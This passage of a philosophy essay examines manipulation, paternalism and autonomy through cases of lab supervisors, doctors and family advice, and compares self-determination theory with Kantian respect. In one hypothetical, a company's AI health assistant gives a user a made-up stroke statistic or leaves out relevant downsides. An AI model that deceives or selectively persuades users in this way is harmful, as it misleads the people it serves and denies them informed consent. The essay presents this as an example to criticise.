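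The warning doesn't always work. A person whose mother has just gone into hospital may be in no state to assess an argument about retirement homes, though they could discuss it calmly over dinner at another time. Stevens and Casey also recommend asking permission before making "momentous" arguments, which bear directly on someone's identity, worldview or central projects. Whether an argument is momentous depends on the listener. A comfortable agnostic might enjoy a debate about God that would distress a believer struggling with unwanted doubts. Since the listener usually knows this better than the speaker, Stevens and Casey say we should normally stop when asked, even if we didn't need permission to start.

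Marshall points out that people who consent to hear an argument may not realise what they will lose if it succeeds, and the speaker often can't explain this without revealing the argument. Being free to stop partway is therefore at least as important as agreeing at the start. Still, asking would have helped Peter a good deal. He could have said, "I've collected some figures on jobs. Do you want them now, later or not at all?"

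### Unrequested, repeated and late reasons

A supervisor who gives an unrequested reason for labeling tubes is rarely being paternalistic. Paternalism in Tsai's sense is meant for the listener's own good, but the supervisor is explaining their own request, and the labels protect patients. Giving an unrequested reason requires more care when it concerns the listener's health, career or family, because the decision is then more clearly the listener's.

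Repeating a reason is riskier, because a technician who hears about mix-ups every Monday may conclude that the supervisor doubts their understanding or their willingness to do the work.

Repeating reasons can also wear people down. Fleisje found ten reluctant patients in about 200 recorded encounters at a Norwegian hospital. One man wanted a general anaesthetic for a kidney-stone operation because he dreaded the needle for a spinal block and didn't want to be awake. The doctor listened to his fears and gave several reasons for the spinal block. When he still wanted the general anaesthetic, she kept arguing until he hesitantly agreed. Fleisje thinks the conversation became paternalistic when the doctor stopped trying to change his mind and pressed for his consent anyway. A recording can't prove that his mind hadn't changed, and Fleisje partly assumes that it hadn't for the sake of argument.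 But the case fits Davis's account better than Tsai's, because the doctor's confidence in her own judgement was hardly an insult when she did know more about anaesthesia, yet the patient seems to have ended up with something he didn't want.

Reasons can come too late as well as too early. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) think a late argument can be more insulting than an early one, because it implies that the listener has already decided badly. It may also leave them anxious about a choice they can no longer change. If Claire has accepted a place in philosophy and turned down the law schools, Peter's salary figures can do little except make her doubt herself. By contrast, if a technician is about to send off an unlabelled rack, the supervisor can still prevent a mix-up by speaking.

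## How true reasons can be used to manipulate

Peter told Claire openly that he wanted her to study law, and he wanted it for her sake. A speaker can also give true and relevant reasons while pursuing a purpose unrelated to those reasons. Suppose the hospital pays a supervisor a bonus for every month when all the tubes are labelled. The supervisor tells the technician that unlabelled tubes look identical and that the laboratory mixed up two patients last year. Both statements are true, and labels do prevent such mistakes. But the supervisor cares only about the bonus, and mentions the patients because this technician is conscientious. With a lazier technician, the supervisor would have threatened an inspection. The technician checks the incident log, agrees that labels matter and puts one on every tube.

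Philosophers would disagree about whether the supervisor manipulated the technician. They usually reserve the word "manipulation" for influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion, but they don't agree on what else it involves.

### Testing the theories on one supervisor

The common idea that manipulation bypasses the target's reason is too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) illustrates it with subliminal advertising as people tend to imagine it, where a hidden message makes someone buy a Coke without any thought. This standard would clear the supervisor, because the technician read the log and thought about it. It would also clear most people we would call manipulators, because someone who gives in to nagging or a guilt trip is still deliberating. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be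 too broad, because a job applicant who dresses up would then be manipulating the interviewers. Cohen (2025) points out in *An Elusive Concept*, a chapter of *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, that smiling at a clerk would count too.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online manipulation, define it instead as hidden influence. As quoted in Klenk (2021), *(Online) manipulation*, they explain that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. This would explain why Marshall objected to canvassers who kept quiet about their training. The supervisor's influence isn't hidden, however, because the technician knows who is speaking, what they want and which facts are supposed to be convincing. The supervisor does hide the bonus, and Radim Bělohrad holds that manipulators always hide their real intentions. By that account,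 the supervisor probably is a manipulator, since talking about patients gives the impression of caring about them.

Both versions face the problem that people also manipulate each other openly. Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill, in which a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" until she cancels the trip. In Klenk's own example, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but she still begins to doubt her plans.

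Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a victim who notices an attempt stops it from being manipulation, which seems to give victims a duty to be alert. This objection is less convincing than the examples, because whether a poisoner commits murder also depends on whether the victim drinks the poison, and nobody blames the victim for drinking it.

Robert Noggle argues that manipulation is a kind of trickery. In 1996 he described it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant. Lying is then one form of manipulation. This account fits Iago well, since he gives Othello unwarranted suspicions as well as false beliefs. It doesn't fit the supervisor, because the technician's belief about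 mix-ups is true, their concern for patients is appropriate, and they are paying attention to the right thing.

The technician may also believe, falsely, that the supervisor cares about patients, but that belief made no difference because the technician relied on the log. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a similar case, in which a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. Klenk argues that if we say the voters' mistake was to act on insincere influence, we come close to defining manipulation as getting people to make the mistake of being manipulated.

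Nagging and sulking don't seem to involve trickery, so some philosophers describe manipulation as a form of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a patient who isn't convinced by a doctor's advice but takes the drug to avoid upsetting the doctor. They place such cases between rational persuasion and coercion. The supervisor does nothing to make refusing unpleasant, so this theory doesn't apply.

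The amount of pressure is a poor guide to whether someone is being coerced. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who offers you a million dollars for them. The offer might be much harder to resist, but only the threat is coercion. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among others. Noggle (2025) tries to give the same account of pressure and trickery, arguing that both lead people into mistakes, since pressure gets them to act against their better judgement. Cohen replies with the case of a parent who ends an argument with a reluctant partner by calling out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" Once the children are cheering, the partner may be wise to give in, and so may not be making a mistake.

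Klenk's own theory does count the supervisor as a manipulator. On this view, manipulators choose a way of influencing people without caring whether it reveals reasons to them. The test is whether the speaker would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. This supervisor was ready to threaten a different technician, and told this one the truth because it would work. Klenk compares manipulation to "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

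The theory doesn't require goodwill. Klenk says a marketer can put up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine without caring about the people who read it, and still not manipulate them. Similarly, a supervisor who wanted the bonus but was only willing to earn it by explaining the job properly would not have manipulated anyone.

Klenk's theory implies that manipulation is very common, since parents often get small children to do things without caring whether the children see why. Klenk accepts this and says that such manipulation is often permissible. The theory is also hard to apply, because it depends on what a speaker would have done in other circumstances, which listeners can rarely find out. But it extends to software more easily than theories that require a plan to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines an algorithm that tries out many versions of a web page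 and keeps whichever sells most. We could say that the algorithm manipulates people because it operates without concern for how its influence works. Other philosophers say that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its designers are at fault for taking too little care.

### Gorin's argument

Klenk's theory builds on an argument in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014). At the time, most philosophers assumed that manipulators must bypass or subvert their target's reasoning. Gorin takes several versions of this assumption and looks for a counterexample to each.

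An unbelieving candidate who quotes Scripture to religious voters doesn't bypass their reasoning, because he needs them to infer that he is like them. A manipulator may not have to interfere with reasoning either, as he would by frightening people. Gorin also imagines a doctor who wants a very old patient to stop demanding an expensive treatment. He only makes use of a bias she already has, by truthfully telling her that 10% of patients don't survive it instead of saying that 90% do, and she decides it is too risky.

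We could say that he still prevented her reasoning from serving her goals. Gorin's next character doesn't do that. He stands to inherit from a cousin who believes that life would be pointless without God, so he gives the cousin the best arguments for atheism he can find, hoping that the cousin will kill himself, and the cousin does. The cousin reasoned correctly from his beliefs, but he arguably had a bad reason for killing himself, so Gorin still needs a case in which the reasons are good by any standard.

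Gorin starts from Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators treat reasons as tools, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Someone who cares only about what works will also use a good reason whenever it works best.

In one of Gorin's cases, a candidate called Green wants to be president only to cut greenhouse gases, but knows she can't win on that issue. She asks pollsters which other policies are popular, adopts them and argues for them persuasively. If these policies are also the right ones, people who vote for her because of them are reasoning well, but Gorin thinks she has manipulated them. Once elected, she pushes through environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. The manipulation may not come from the reasons she gave, though, because she also seems to have played down something her voters would have wanted to know. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021)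 lists deliberately concealing an unpopular policy as an example of political manipulation in its own right.

Gorin's other case is a better example. Suppose I plan to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, I spend those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can easily check. Then I have to leave the country for good, and I never tell the lie. You reasoned well throughout and made better decisions because of me. But I cared whether my advice was good for you only because it would get you to believe me later.

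Gorin later proposed a definition, which Cohen quotes and criticises. Under this definition, one way to manipulate people is to get them to do something you believe they have good enough reason to do, when that reason isn't what moves you. The supervisor did this. But Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that manipulators try to make people respond badly to the reasons they have, by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. The technician did the right thing for the right reason, so on Renzo's account the supervisor didn't manipulate anyone.

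### Whether this is only bad character

Someone could accept everything in Gorin's story about the lie and still say that I was a bad person who happened to do you good. On this view, you can criticise my character but not what I did to you, because you got sound advice and nothing went wrong in your thinking.

This objection has some force because people often have mixed motives. In an example of Cohen's, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would meet people who could help her career. He also hopes she will bring a friend he wants to date. Few people would say that David manipulated Dina. If an ulterior motive were enough, much good advice would count as manipulation.

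Gorin's story suggests a reply. Suppose you read my journal a year later and discover the plot. You would think less of me, but you would also reasonably conclude that I had been manipulating you for two months and that you trusted me as a result. Your complaint would be about how I treated you, because I chose each piece of advice for its effect on your trust. If my bad character had never influenced what I said, you would have had nothing to complain about.

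The reply works best when the motive shapes what the speaker does. David's hopes made him glad to answer, but Dina had asked, and he might well have told her the same thing anyway. Cohen then changes the story so that Dina is attracted to David and he knows it. David approaches her unasked and gives her the same true advice about the party. Now his motive explains why he spoke at all, and he can expect her to hear the advice as an invitation. Cohen thinks this version is manipulation.

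The supervisor's case falls between the two. The bonus determined which reason the technician heard. But an honest supervisor would have given the same reason, and the technician confirmed it independently, so the technician has less to complain about than you would after reading my journal.

### Leaving out a true fact

A speaker with better motives can still manipulate by leaving something out. Suppose there is no bonus, and the supervisor believes that labels prevent mistakes. The laboratory has a barcode reader that catches most mix-ups, but the supervisor thinks labels are still worthwhile because barcodes sometimes smudge. The supervisor suspects that a new technician who heard about the reader would decide labels were pointless, so the supervisor gives mix-ups as the reason for labeling and doesn't mention the reader.

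Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions, all of which must hold.

| Condition | What it requires | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive aim | The speaker is trying to convince the listener of something | The supervisor wants the technician to believe that labels are worthwhile |
| Sincere thesis | The speaker thinks it is true and justified | The supervisor believes it because barcodes smudge |
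| Misleading evidence | The speaker knows a true fact that the listener might count heavily against it | The reader catches most mix-ups |
| Deliberate suppression | The speaker leaves the fact out for that reason | The supervisor doesn't mention the reader |
| Innocent expectations | The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission | The technician assumes this is the whole story |

The definition requires an aim to persuade, so it doesn't cover someone who leaves out a red herring just to keep a discussion on topic. A speaker can still rationally manipulate someone who already agrees with them by concealing doubts.

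The requirement of sincerity separates rational manipulation from more ordinary dishonesty. A supervisor who thought labels were useless would simply be misleading the technician.

The condition about misleading evidence covers only facts that the speaker knows and expects the listener to care about, so speakers don't have to search their memory for objections. Breakey adds that leaving out something the listener already knows isn't plausibly manipulation, since the listener can bring it up.

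Suppression has to be deliberate, so a supervisor who has only thirty seconds can mention just the best argument without suppressing the others. Lack of time is no excuse if the two of them discuss labels every week. Mentioning the barcode reader only in small print so that nobody notices it counts as suppression, but giving stronger evidence more prominence does not.

Whether the condition about innocent expectations is met depends more on the setting than on the speaker. If the technician had good reason to expect a one-sided case, they could allow for it and ask someone else.

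Gorin worries about schemers, even if they are willing to tell you every relevant fact, while Breakey worries about a kind of persuader who may have excellent motives. The supervisor with the bonus isn't a rational manipulator in Breakey's sense, unless the technician would count the bonus itself against the claim that labels matter.

### Three grounds for calling it wrong

Breakey's first objection to rational manipulation is that the listener hasn't consented to it. The technician was willing to listen to the supervisor's reasons but never agreed to have them filtered. Persuaders usually present themselves as giving a full and frank case, because that is more convincing, and the listener agrees to that kind of conversation. Breakey says that rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test", since it doesn't work if the listener understands what the persuader is doing. This test is close to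 the Kantian requirement of possible consent.

Another ground is epistemic autonomy, people's standing as thinkers who can assess evidence for themselves. The supervisor expects the technician to draw the wrong conclusion about the barcode reader, and so does that part of the thinking for them. In practice, a technician who finds out about the reader later may also give up on labels and stop trusting the supervisor. And if the supervisor is wrong about labels, the technician has had no chance to point it out.

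Breakey's remaining argument appeals to personal autonomy. Even if the supervisor reasons better than the technician, the technician's judgement is for running the technician's own life. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij objects that people often want true beliefs only as a means to something else. Jurors, for example, want to reach the right verdict, so we don't interfere with their autonomy by keeping misleading evidence from them. Breakey accepts that jurors would agree to such limits, but argues that people generally value making up their own minds as well.

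Consent seems the best ground in the case of the tubes. Few people's life plans depend on their opinion of labels, so personal autonomy matters less here than it would if Peter had hidden the best figures on philosophy careers from Claire.

One could still argue that some manipulation is justified if it leads people to the truth. The philosopher Stephen John thinks that scientists sometimes have good reason to hide how science works. He argues that the public has an idealised picture of science, so people who learn about normal practices, such as leaving out certain data, may wrongly stop believing in global warming. Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as instruments. People also tend to overrate their own judgement, which makes them too ready to think that others need managing. Breakey allows exceptions only in rare and urgent cases where a great deal is at stake.

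### Where listeners expect one side of the case

In some settings everyone knows that speakers will be selective. Courts tell jurors that the rules exclude certain kinds of evidence, such as some evidence of a defendant's past misconduct. Arguing for their own side is a recognised part of the job for politicians and salespeople, though they still shouldn't lie. In an openly hostile debate, neither side expects help from the other. A scientist explaining vaccines doesn't have to cover conspiracy theories, because listeners know what a scientist is likely to talk about. Breakey thinks teachers can often leave out facts that would confuse children, as long as the children will eventually be able to judge that decision for themselves.

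In other settings, it is less clear whether listeners should expect a speaker to leave things out. A newspaper columnist may have well-known political views but no duty to defend them, and fair-minded columnists do discuss evidence against their own side. Patients expect a doctor to recommend a treatment, but the doctor also has to obtain informed consent, so patients may expect to hear anything that could change their decision. If your best friend sells cars, you may assume the friendship comes before the sale. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is possible in all these cases, because the listener has no compelling reason to expect an omission.

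A supervisor is in much the same position as the doctor. Technicians expect managers to promote the hospital's rules but also rely on them to explain the job. The supervisor could avoid the problem by saying, "I'm only giving you the case for labels. Ask Priya if you want the other side."

### Whether anyone can define manipulation

The 2026 revision of the encyclopedia entry raises problems for most of the definitions it discusses and doesn't settle on one. It leaves open whether Noggle's latest claim about pressure will prove convincing. Some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, and Cohen's book develops this idea at length. Its second chapter, *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen, 2025), argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are so interwoven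 that we can't identify manipulation by contrasting the two. The third chapter, *Manipulation* (Cohen, 2025), treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with a set of typical features, none of them essential.

The encyclopedia lists several of these features, including exploiting someone's psychological weaknesses, hiding what one is doing and having effects that the target doesn't want. Cohen connects them through the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. The more of these features an influence has, the more clearly it is manipulation, with no sharp boundary. The supervisor with the bonus worked out what would persuade this technician and didn't mention the bonus, but had no unwanted effect on them, so the case is borderline, which seems about right. The drawback is that people who disagree about such a case have no agreed way to settle it.

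Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. A later chapter, *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen, 2025), rejects the claim that manipulation necessarily shows disrespect. Many other philosophers think there is at least a presumption against manipulation. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as manipulation. Cohen includes many small kindnesses that make social life less awkward, such as putting an insecure person at ease, and the more of these we include, the more harmless manipulation looks on the whole.

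Other philosophers think we can manage without a definition of manipulation. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is only ever wrong because it infringes some other right. Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that bothers us and asking whether it is a problem. This approach is more useful to someone who has to decide what to tell a technician.

### Three practical tests

One test, following Klenk, is whether the speaker would have chosen a bad reason if it had worked better. The supervisor with the bonus fails this test, but the one who kept quiet about the barcode reader may pass it.

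The test gets the wrong result in Cohen's story about Michael and Rachel. Michael thinks Rachel should stop looking for a job and do a master's degree, which is excellent advice and what he plans to do himself. But Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he gives his advice unenthusiastically to keep her from guessing his plans. He passes the test because he chose his reason for being a good one, yet Cohen considers this manipulation. Rachel could fairly object that he was managing her, though some people might call it tact.

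We can also ask whether the speaker withheld something they knew the listener would want to consider. The supervisor who didn't mention the barcode reader fails this test. But a speaker can also manipulate someone without leaving anything out, by carefully choosing the order in which they present the facts. In another of Cohen's examples, you want a colleague to be furious with a particular woman. You report a blunder that he will immediately suspect her of, and you wait a few sentences before saying that someone else was responsible. By then he is already angry with her, and the correction doesn't completely undo it.

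Finally, we can ask whether the influence would still work if the speaker disclosed its purpose. The supervisor with the bonus could probably say, "I get paid extra if you do this, but look at the log," and still convince the technician. If the other supervisor said, "There's something I'm not telling you, because you'd take it the wrong way," the technician would almost certainly ask what it was.

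This test misses manipulation that works in the open. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a mother who gets her way over a trifle by reminding her daughter how hard it was to raise her. The daughter sees what her mother is doing but still feels guilty enough to give in. Bělohrad answers that the mother couldn't state her intention outright and still succeed. That may be true of many guilt trips, but Cohen points to placebo pills that seem to help patients even when doctors tell them the pills are placebos. It is debatable whether such an honest doctor is manipulating anyone, so the mother is the better example.

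The disclosure test can also wrongly classify people as manipulative. A customer who keeps quiet about how badly they want a particular carpet isn't manipulating the seller, even though telling the seller would lose them any chance of a discount.

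## Where the psychological and the Kantian standards agree and differ

A supervisor who followed only the motivation research would talk to the technician in much the same way as one who followed only Kant. Both would explain about mix-ups, listen to the complaint about barcodes and avoid threats. The two standards differ mainly on things the technician can't see, such as whether the supervisor believes the story about last year's mix-up, what the supervisor has left out, and why the supervisor is talking about patients at all.

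The table compares autonomy support with the Kantian conditions. The last column covers the experiments with dots, Chinese and statistics.

| Item | Autonomy support | Kantian respect | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a reason | Helps people accept a dull task | Persuaders should offer reasons for the listener to assess | Varied |
| Taking the other's perspective | Admit that the task may be dull, and hear complaints | Consider the listener's objections and abilities | Partly varied, through a sentence of sympathy |
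| Avoiding pressure | No threats, guilt or "you must" | No force, and nothing that obstructs the listener's judgement | Varied, through wording |
| Leaving room to refuse | Offer choice and accept the decision | Accept a refusal, or say plainly that there is no choice | Wording varied; people could stop during the free period with the dots |
| Truth | Usually taken for granted | The speaker must believe the reason | Assumed |
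| Full disclosure | Give the information relevant to the choice | The attempt must survive disclosure of its purpose; Kantians dispute how many facts to volunteer | Never measured |
| The speaker's purpose | Should show in a sincere, unpressuring manner | Must be one the listener could agree to | Assumed, never varied |

The experiments test wording best, because a researcher can easily write two versions of an instruction. They are weaker at testing the effect of taking a participant's perspective, because the sympathetic passage may not fit the person reading it. Jang gave the same one to everyone who received the rationale, whether they loved statistics or dreaded the lesson.

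Deci and Ryan (2012), in *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing*, ask more than this of doctors and nurses. Resnicow and McMaster had suggested that some patients, such as rural African American women and Mexican Americans with diabetes, preferred doctors to tell them what to do. Deci and Ryan reply that patients within any group differ a lot, so a doctor should find out what each patient wants. If a patient wants a firm recommendation, giving her one supports her autonomy. But they don't endorse telling patients what to do and expecting them to obey, and they know of no evidence that controlling patients works. A Kantian could give the same advice because a patient who asks for a recommendation hasn't agreed to take orders.

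Researchers only needed participants to believe the reason, so they had no cause to vary whether it was true. Disclosure and purpose are harder to study with the usual questionnaires. A participant who ticks "I felt free" can't report a fact that the experimenter kept from them. Bradshaw and Ryan say in *Autonomy Deeply Considered* that a few self-report items can often assess autonomy effectively but can't capture everything the theory means by it.

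The theory can accommodate these matters better than the experiments can. Deci and Ryan count people as controlled when others pressure them "whether through coercion or seduction", and a seduced person may not feel pressured.

### Four versions of one request

Suppose a company's AI health assistant asks a user, Ruth, to record her blood pressure every day. Suppose also that a daily record would help her doctor choose a treatment, but that keeping one makes some people anxious. The company's staff decide what the assistant tells her, so we can judge them as the speakers whether or not software has beliefs or purposes.

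In the honest version, the staff adapt a script that Deci and Ryan wrote for doctors whose patients smoke. In it, the doctor recommends trying to stop, admits that tobacco can be comforting and is hard to give up, and promises to respect either decision. The staff write to Ruth, "A daily record would help your doctor choose the right treatment. It's a chore, and some people find that it makes them worry. It's your decision, and you can stop whenever you like." She thinks it over, agrees, and comes to see the record as worth keeping.

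In the false version, Ruth reads that people who keep a daily record halve their risk of a stroke, a figure the staff made up. The wording is just as friendly as before. Ruth's father died of a stroke, so the reason matters to her. Keeping the record becomes part of how she looks after herself and her family, and she would do it even if nobody checked.

In the selective version, Ruth reads only the true reason about treatment. The staff chose that reason because people like her respond to it, and they left out the anxiety because she once mentioned that she worries about her health. If they sincerely think the record would be good for her, this is rational manipulation. Ruth agrees and values the record, at least at first.

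In the refused version, Ruth gets the same message as in the honest one and says no. She once kept a diary of her weight and thought about little else for a year. The company accepts her answer and sends no reminders.

| Version | Supportive manner | Internalization | Kantian respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False | Yes, as researchers usually measure it | Yes | No |
| Selective | Mostly | Yes, at first | No |
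| Refused | Yes | No | Yes |

The false and refused versions show that a request can meet either standard without meeting the other. When Ruth adopts the invented figure, she internalizes a reason from people who aren't respecting her. When she turns down the honest request, they respect her but she internalizes nothing. The honest version can't show this difference because it meets both standards.

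Ruth's motivation would not reveal that she had been given the false version. She isn't recording her blood pressure to please the assistant or to avoid feeling guilty, and she would score near the integrated end of the scale on a questionnaire about her reasons. A researcher who measured only internalization would rate the lie above the honest request that she refused, and so would a company that only counted readings.

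Self-determination theorists needn't call Ruth's refusal a failure, because she had her own reasons and acted on them willingly. But they might not drop the subject at once. When patients don't want to hear about a risk, Deci and Ryan suggest taking an interest in why. The assistant could ask about the diary and offer a weekly reading instead, and a Kantian wouldn't object. If the assistant kept asking until Ruth gave in, as the Norwegian doctor did with the kidney-stone patient, it would meet neither standard.

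The selective version is less clear-cut, because autonomy support covers some omissions better than others. Both standards favour mentioning the anxiety, since people may dislike that about the task. But suppose the staff had left out that the company sells the readings to insurers. Sympathising with Ruth about the chore would not have revealed this. Deci and Ryan's advice to give patients the information relevant to their choices might cover it, though they have health risks in mind. The Kantian objection is more direct, because the staff kept quiet to stop Ruth from weighing something she would care about.

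### Whether "ought" puts pressure on people

To produce introjected regulation in the lesson in Chinese, Reeve and his colleagues appealed to what a good teacher should do. Kant would have found this choice odd. Arvanitis (2017) explains in *Autonomy and morality* that, for Kant, duty is the objective necessity of an action from obligation, and a good will follows it whatever the person's inclinations. Telling someone about a duty can therefore be a direct appeal to their reason.

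Deci and Ryan are also wary of "should" when patients use it about themselves. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method that began in the treatment of addiction, encourages patients to talk about how and why they might change. Miller and Rose suggested that more of this talk produces more change. Deci and Ryan reply that the kind of talk matters, and they expect people who talk about their options and values to keep up a change better than people who dwell on what they should do or on pressure from their families.

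The disagreement could be about tone, guilt or content, and tone explains some of it. People can speak kindly about duties, as in "I think you owe her a phone call, though I know it'll be awful." The Chinese lesson didn't include a gentle "ought" like this, so it can't show what effect one would have had. The bibliography *Autonomy-Supportive Practices* includes a 2022 article by Legate and Weinstein on whether a message can communicate a mandate, in their case to stay at home during the COVID-19 pandemic, and also support autonomy.

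The two standards largely agree about guilt. A trainee who studies Chinese to avoid feeling like a bad teacher is managing their own feelings, and neither Kant nor Deci and Ryan would call that autonomous. But duties don't always involve guilt, since someone can think "I ought to vote" and go to the polling station happily. Medical Xpress (2006) describes research by the psychologist Kennon Sheldon on older adults' greater willingness to pay taxes, tip for service and vote.

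The content of a rationale seems to matter most. "A good teacher should learn this" puts trainees' standing as teachers at stake without explaining what would be wrong with skipping the lesson. They can obey it or feel bad about it, but they have nothing to check. "Some of your pupils' parents speak only Chinese, and if a child falls ill you may be the only adult who can tell them" is also about what a teacher ought to do, but a trainee can ask how many such parents there are. The first rationale is more like telling students that tae bo is "important for their future", which left them feeling more inner pressure. Kantians have as much reason as psychologists to prefer the second, because it gives the trainee something to assess.

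Listeners also differ in how they respond to moral messages. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) summarise a study in which Legault and colleagues measured people's antiracist intentions before and after an antiracist message. The message strengthened intentions only among people high in "asserted" autonomy, roughly the kind people claim for themselves, and not among those high in "assisted" autonomy, which depends more on support from others. So a moral appeal can motivate people who feel in charge of their own conduct, but comparing listeners can't show which kind of "ought" works best.

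The two standards still conflict over duties, even when the speaker is gentle and gives grounds. The successful group in the Chinese lesson heard about a useful teaching skill, which is a reason only for people who want that skill. Kant thought that duties bind us whatever we want. Suppose an instructor tells a trainee surgeon that washing her hands will help her develop professionally, and adds that it's up to her. She does have that reason, but she would have to wash her hands even if she didn't care about her development, and the instructor is wrong to say it's up to her. A speaker who followed the motivation research too literally could present every obligation as an optional way to get something the listener wants.

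Self-determination theorists can avoid this by treating the rule as structure, stating it clearly and explaining the danger to patients. By contrast, "It's your decision" is accurate for Ruth, so the assistant would mislead her if it told her that she owed her family a daily record.

### Why someone dives in to save a drowning man

Arvanitis tries to give Kantian ethics a psychology. Kant placed the free will outside the empirical world, where no upbringing, feeling or reward could cause its choices, which makes it hard to study scientifically. Arvanitis keeps what seems to be Kant's simpler point, that an act isn't moral if the person's reasons for it lie in something beyond the act, such as a payment. On this account, rewards and feelings may be present as long as they don't move the person to act.

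The main example is a drowning man. A swimmer who dives in because they love cold water and a challenge has intrinsic motivation, which Kant would see as only an inclination. A swimmer who wants a reward has external regulation, and one who wants to prove their own bravery has introjected regulation. A swimmer who believes that every human life is valuable has identified regulation. Arvanitis reserves integrated regulation for a swimmer who also considers the danger and the distress it would cause their loved ones, and still endorses the principle that they ought to help.

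Arvanitis treats the rescue by the swimmer with integrated regulation as a true moral act by Kantian standards. The swimmer with identified regulation might have turned back after remembering their own children, but the integrated swimmer has already considered them.

Arvanitis also extends the three conditions from the dots experiment to moral teaching. The teacher should explain why a norm matters, admit that it can conflict with what people feel like doing, and let them take responsibility for following it. This is a prediction because, as Arvanitis acknowledges, self-determination researchers had not explicitly studied how moral norms develop.

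People might also integrate bad values, bringing a cruel principle into harmony with everything else they believe. Arvanitis answers that all people share the three psychological needs, so they will most easily integrate norms that support those needs. Justice protects autonomy and competence, and solidarity protects relatedness. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas reaches the same two principles by asking what people presuppose when they communicate. Arvanitis argues that harmful norms survive only through rewards, punishments or threats to self-esteem, and quotes Ryan and Deci's claim that malevolent crimes are not "typically" autonomously motivated.

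"Typically" allows exceptions, and one sincere, untroubled fanatic is enough to show that integration doesn't guarantee morality. A close-knit group might also meet all its members' needs while treating outsiders badly. Arvanitis adds that norms which depend on rewards and punishments aren't true moral norms, but this confuses why people follow a rule with whether the rule is right. If most drivers stopped at crossings only because they feared a fine, they would still owe it to pedestrians to stop.

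Curren and Ryan (2020), in *Moral Self-Determination*, make the gap between the traditions look smaller by pointing out that Kant's moral theory was also concerned with the development of good character. They also include the missing standard in their definition of moral motivation as "reason-responsive appropriate valuing", which means responding to moral reasons and to the value of persons and of everything else that has value. The fanatic values something wholeheartedly but not appropriately. Because the definition requires valuing to be appropriate, a psychologist can't establish that someone is morally motivated just by asking about their motives, and somebody also has to judge what is worth valuing.

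In the later *Philosophical Perspectives on Autonomy in Self-Determination Theory* (2023), Arvanitis and Kalliris offer a "compatibilist" account of how personal autonomy relates to moral autonomy. Compatibilists hold that people can be free even though their choices have causes. Arvanitis and Kalliris find that self-determination theory agrees mostly with philosophers' accounts of personal autonomy, roughly the ability to run one's own life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* treats autonomy as a right separately from personal and moral autonomy. Ruth's complaint about the invented figure is mainly about her rights, so an account of how she governs herself can only partly explain it.

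### Endorsing an action and agreeing to one's treatment

Deci and Ryan themselves link their theory to philosophy through the idea of reflective endorsement. When people act autonomously, they write, the course of action "is (or would be) reflectively self-endorsed", meaning that people stand behind what they are doing, or would if they thought about it. Deci and Ryan cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in support, but lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) point out that his idea isn't quite the same. Frankfurt was concerned with whether people identify with their desires, while Deci and Ryan are concerned with whether people endorse their actions. A man might endorse apologising to a colleague while disowning the wish to look good that prompted the apology.

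*Acting as One* uses language close to Kant's when it describes people as having inherent capacities to reflect on values and accept or reject them. Some philosophers doubt that such reflection can explain autonomy. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that undemanding tests of rational reflection face fatal counterexamples, while stricter ones exclude people we would ordinarily consider autonomous. It proposes that people are autonomous when their actions come from their substantive commitments. A father who gets up at night for a crying baby doesn't review his reasons first, and nobody thinks him less autonomous for that. The words "or would be" allow Deci and Ryan to include him, since he would endorse getting up if someone asked.

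Ruth is a harder case. After reading the invented figure, she reflects and endorses keeping the record. On further reflection, she would still endorse it if she knew only what the company told her, but she might not if she also knew that the figure was false. *A self-determination theory account of self-authorship* argues that being the author of one's own life is best understood from the viewpoint of the person whose life it is. That is a good argument against a company that thinks it knows better than Ruth, but she can't see the lie from her own viewpoint.

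We could require that people would still endorse their actions if they knew the relevant facts. This would bring reflective endorsement close to Korsgaard's test, in which the lender must be able to agree to what the borrower is really doing. But reflective endorsement would still concern what a person does, while the Kantian test concerns what other people do to her. Suppose Ruth discovers the lie, looks into the matter and decides to keep the record anyway because it helps her doctor. She now endorses the action with full information, but she can still be angry with the company because she had no chance to agree to being misled.

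### Good results and limits on conduct

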